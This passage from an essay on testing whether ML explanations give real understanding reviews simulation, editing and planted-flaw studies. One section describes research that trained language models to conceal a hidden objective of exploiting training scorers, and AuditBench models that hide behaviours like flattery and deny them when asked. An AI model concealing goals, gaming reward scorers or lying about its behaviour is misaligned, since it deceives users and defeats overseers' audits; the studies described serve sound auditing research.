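The student test prevents a trick that would defeat an ordinary simulation test. An explanation method could highlight the first word of a review whenever the output was negative and the second whenever it was positive. Anyone who knew this code could predict every output. The code doesn't help students in the student test, because they already see the outputs while learning and see no explanations afterwards. An explanation that listed all the teacher's parameters would still let a student of the same design copy the teacher, so Pruthi and colleagues allowed only highlighted text as explanations and used students of several designs.

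One check used film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that supported their verdicts. With 600 reviews to learn from, these highlights raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Using the same highlights in another way left it at 75.2%, so a poor result may be due to how the student uses the highlights. Among automatic methods, the most helpful were Integrated Gradients and attention, which highlights the words a network weights most heavily as it processes a text. LIME and plain gradients helped least.

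A student can still pass without learning anything specific to its teacher. If the teacher is usually right about film reviews, anything that helps the student understand them will also make it agree with the teacher more often. The student is also a program that can study thousands of examples, so a person might learn nothing from the same highlights.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, applied a simulation test and a student test to the same explanations. Small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows the change in the percentage of answers that matched exactly for one of the small models, Llama 3 8B.

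| Explanation of the first answer | Predictor's improvement | Student's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | −1.0 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| The influential text, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Reasons given after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 24.0 | 15.3 |

The first column probably overstates what the predictor learned about Llama. The prompt Hong and Roth print for the predictor contains both questions and the first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore supplies facts the predictor needs for the second question. In one example, the predictor guessed that an "Office of Eastern Medicine" dated from 1890, then changed its prediction once the reasoning showed that the passage mentioned no such office. Even a randomly chosen sentence helped by 4.5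 points. The students could read the passage, and only chain-of-thought reasoning helped them much.

Llama's own reasoning improved predictions of its answers by 24.0 points, and reasoning borrowed from two other models improved them by 19.0 and 22.8. As in Mayne's experiment, most of the benefit was not specific to the model. The fluent rewriting was much less useful for prediction than a plain quotation, although generated prose made Truss's participants feel that they understood a model better.

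### Changing a model's outputs

Prediction is a hard test for people who have seen only a few examples, and it may miss partial knowledge. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), another study Lipton co-wrote, participants also edited hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence in its prediction that a review was genuine or fake. People can tell fake reviews from real ones only about 60% of the time, while the two models in the study were right 88% and 90% of the time, so common sense was little help in guessing what the models relied on.

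Participants practised on 20 reviews, with highlights on the words that an explanation method rated as important. They could watch the model's confidence change as they edited the text. After every two practice reviews, they did a test review without highlights. They were not allowed to change what a review said about the stay. One of the models was linear, and its highlights came directly from its weights.

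| Linear model | Practice reviews | Test reviews (no highlights) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the model's verdict, control group | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Changed the model's verdict, highlights group | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| Average fall in confidence, control group | 8.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Average fall in confidence, highlights group | 21.3 points | 8.9 points |

While the highlights were on screen, people could change the model's verdict by rewriting the highlighted text, and they made over 40% of their edits there. This advantage in changing verdicts almost disappeared once the highlights were removed. A tester who left them on screen would have mistaken following the highlights for understanding the model. Some learning did last, since the highlights group still lowered the model's confidence by three points more than the control group. Both groups predicted the model's verdicts little better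 than chance.

The other model was BERT, which is much harder to interpret. Highlights from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help people lower its confidence in the test. A linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT did help, along with a list of the words it weighted most heavily. Rudin, and Babic and Cohen, object to this kind of explanation, in which a second model stands in for the first, yet it helped people lower the confidence of BERT itself. That is good evidence against the claim that post-hoc explanations cannot give understanding. The ability was narrow, though, since someone may know that replacing "My husband and I" with "We" makes a review look less fake without knowing how the model weighs that phrase against the rest.

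### Finding planted flaws

The husky experiment suggests another test, in which researchers build a model with a known fault, give people explanations of the model's predictions, and see whether they find the fault. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with several kinds of fault. Some heatmaps revealed that an image classifier relied on the background, but they did not reliably expose wrong labels in the training data. When people were given heatmaps and asked to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for sale, they mostly ignored the heatmaps and looked at whether the predicted labels were right. A person can therefore pass this kind of test by rejecting a faulty model for its wrong answers, without understanding the fault.

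A second study by Adebayo and colleagues, published in 2022, examined whether explanations help people who do not know what fault to look for. The researchers trained image models to rely on an artificial signal, such as a visible tag or a blurred background. Three types of explanation were ineffective at revealing an unknown signal, especially the blur, which has no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model did not use. Tests with planted flaws therefore need to include sound models too. Otherwise, the tester would miss these false alarms, and a participant who always reported a fault would get a perfect score.

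In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective in a language model. They trained it to do whatever it believed the automatic scoring systems used in training would reward, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. But the training data included documents describing the scoring systems' flaws, so a team could learn a great deal by searching them, without any explanation of how the model worked.

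AuditBench, a larger collection published in 2026 by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked, so their explanations of it are false by design. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not help the agent, and it succeeded most often with tools that only prompted the models in many varied ways. Such prompting is a good way to find bad behaviour, but the agent could report that a model flatters users without identifying what in the model causes it.

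Planted flaws are useful for testing because researchers know the right answer. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the behaviour into the model.

### Questions an explanation cannot answer

People who understand an explanation should also know what it doesn't tell them. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that decided on credit-card limits, and included questions that the explanations could not answer. Participants usually read the explanations correctly, but often invented the missing information. For example, some inferred how important a feature was from the shape of a curve showing how that feature affected the output.

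Giving people further explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first states what the current explanation cannot support and then offers another that answers the question. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. A cautious participant could pass this test by answering "it doesn't say" every time, so the test needs a balance of questions that the explanation can and cannot answer.

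### A combined study with invented numbers

One study could combine several of these controls and measure people's confidence as well as their ability. It would need a group that sees no explanation, because the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked professional fraud analysts to judge real transactions. The analysts were less accurate when they saw a model's score as well as the transaction data, and adding explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The explanations therefore seemed to help compared with the score alone, but analysts were less accurate with both than with only the transaction data.

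The study also needs a group that sees explanations of the wrong model. Suppose researchers are testing a method for explaining the postcode lender's model, which rejects every applicant from a flagged postcode. A second lender's model rejects every applicant with a low income.

1. The researchers randomly assign 600 people to three groups of 200. Everyone studies the same 20 past applications: ten refused, from people with low incomes in flagged postcodes, and ten approved, from people with higher incomes elsewhere. Both models would have made all 20 decisions.
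2. One group sees no explanations. The real group sees the method's explanations of the postcode model. The matched group sees its explanations of the income model, with the same length and layout, and believes that they describe the postcode model. Separate raters confirm that the two sets are equally convincing.
3. Everyone may submit five applications of their own to the postcode model and see the decisions.
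4. The researchers remove the explanations, and participants rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand the model.
5. Participants predict the postcode model's decisions on 40 new applications from the same postcodes, without feedback. In 20 of them the model departs from common sense, by refusing people with higher incomes or approving people with low ones. Only those 20 count.

Someone who had learned nothing and assumed that lenders refuse poor people would get the 20 ordinary applications right and the other 20 wrong. The test includes the ordinary ones so that participants cannot succeed by reversing every guess. To avoid relying on their own idea of common sense, the researchers could ask outsiders to predict the decisions, then pick cases that most outsiders get wrong.

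The five trial applications make the study fair to defenders of post-hoc explanation because they let people in the matched group discover that their explanations are wrong. Anyone who doubts the income explanation can raise an applicant's income and see that the model still rejects the application. Without the trials, the matched group would be bound to feel as confident as the real group.

The study yields two measures:

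understanding gained = accuracy of the real group − accuracy of the matched group

unearned confidence = self-rating of the matched group − self-rating of the group with no explanation

The matched group shows how confident people would have been if the explanation had been false, which is what the definition of warranted understanding requires. All the figures below are invented.

| | No explanation | Matched | Real | Measure |
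|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result A:** accuracy | 45% | 44% | 47% | Understanding gained: 3 points |
| Self-rating | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | Unearned confidence: 1.1 |
| **Result B:** accuracy | 45% | 44% | 78% | Understanding gained: 34 points |
| Self-rating | 3.6 | 3.7 | 5.0 | Unearned confidence: 0.1 |
| **Result C:** accuracy | 45% | 44% | 78% | Understanding gained: 34 points |
| Self-rating | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | Unearned confidence: 1.1 |

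If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of 200 has a standard error of 20 × √(2/200) = 2 points. Chance could easily explain the 3-point gain in result A, but not a gain of 34 points. If self-ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error is 0.14, so chance could easily explain an increase of 0.1 but not one of 1.1.

Result A would support Lipton. People would have learned almost nothing about the model from the method's explanations, but even explanations of the wrong model would have made them feel they understood it. This could happen with the version of SHAP that gives income nearly as much credit as the postcode.

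Result B would count against the argument. It would mean that people learned what the model does, and that those given false explanations noticed something was wrong. Step 1 (people do not check explanations) and step 6 (a sense of understanding is weak evidence of understanding) would both fail in this setting.

Result C would refute the critics' claim that the explanations cannot give understanding, but it would support their other claim, because users would feel much the same whether their explanation was true or false. Baer's experiment with heatmaps points towards something like this. The study could underestimate what people learned if the two models shared some of their reasons, as may have happened in Mayne's swap, so the researchers need a second model whose reasons they know are different.

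The researchers could also test Lipton's warning about optimization by running the study on an explanation method, letting its developer adjust the method until users like it better, and running the study again with new participants. If Lipton is right, unearned confidence should rise without a matching gain in understanding. If understanding rises as much as confidence, users' approval was a reasonable guide for that method and model.
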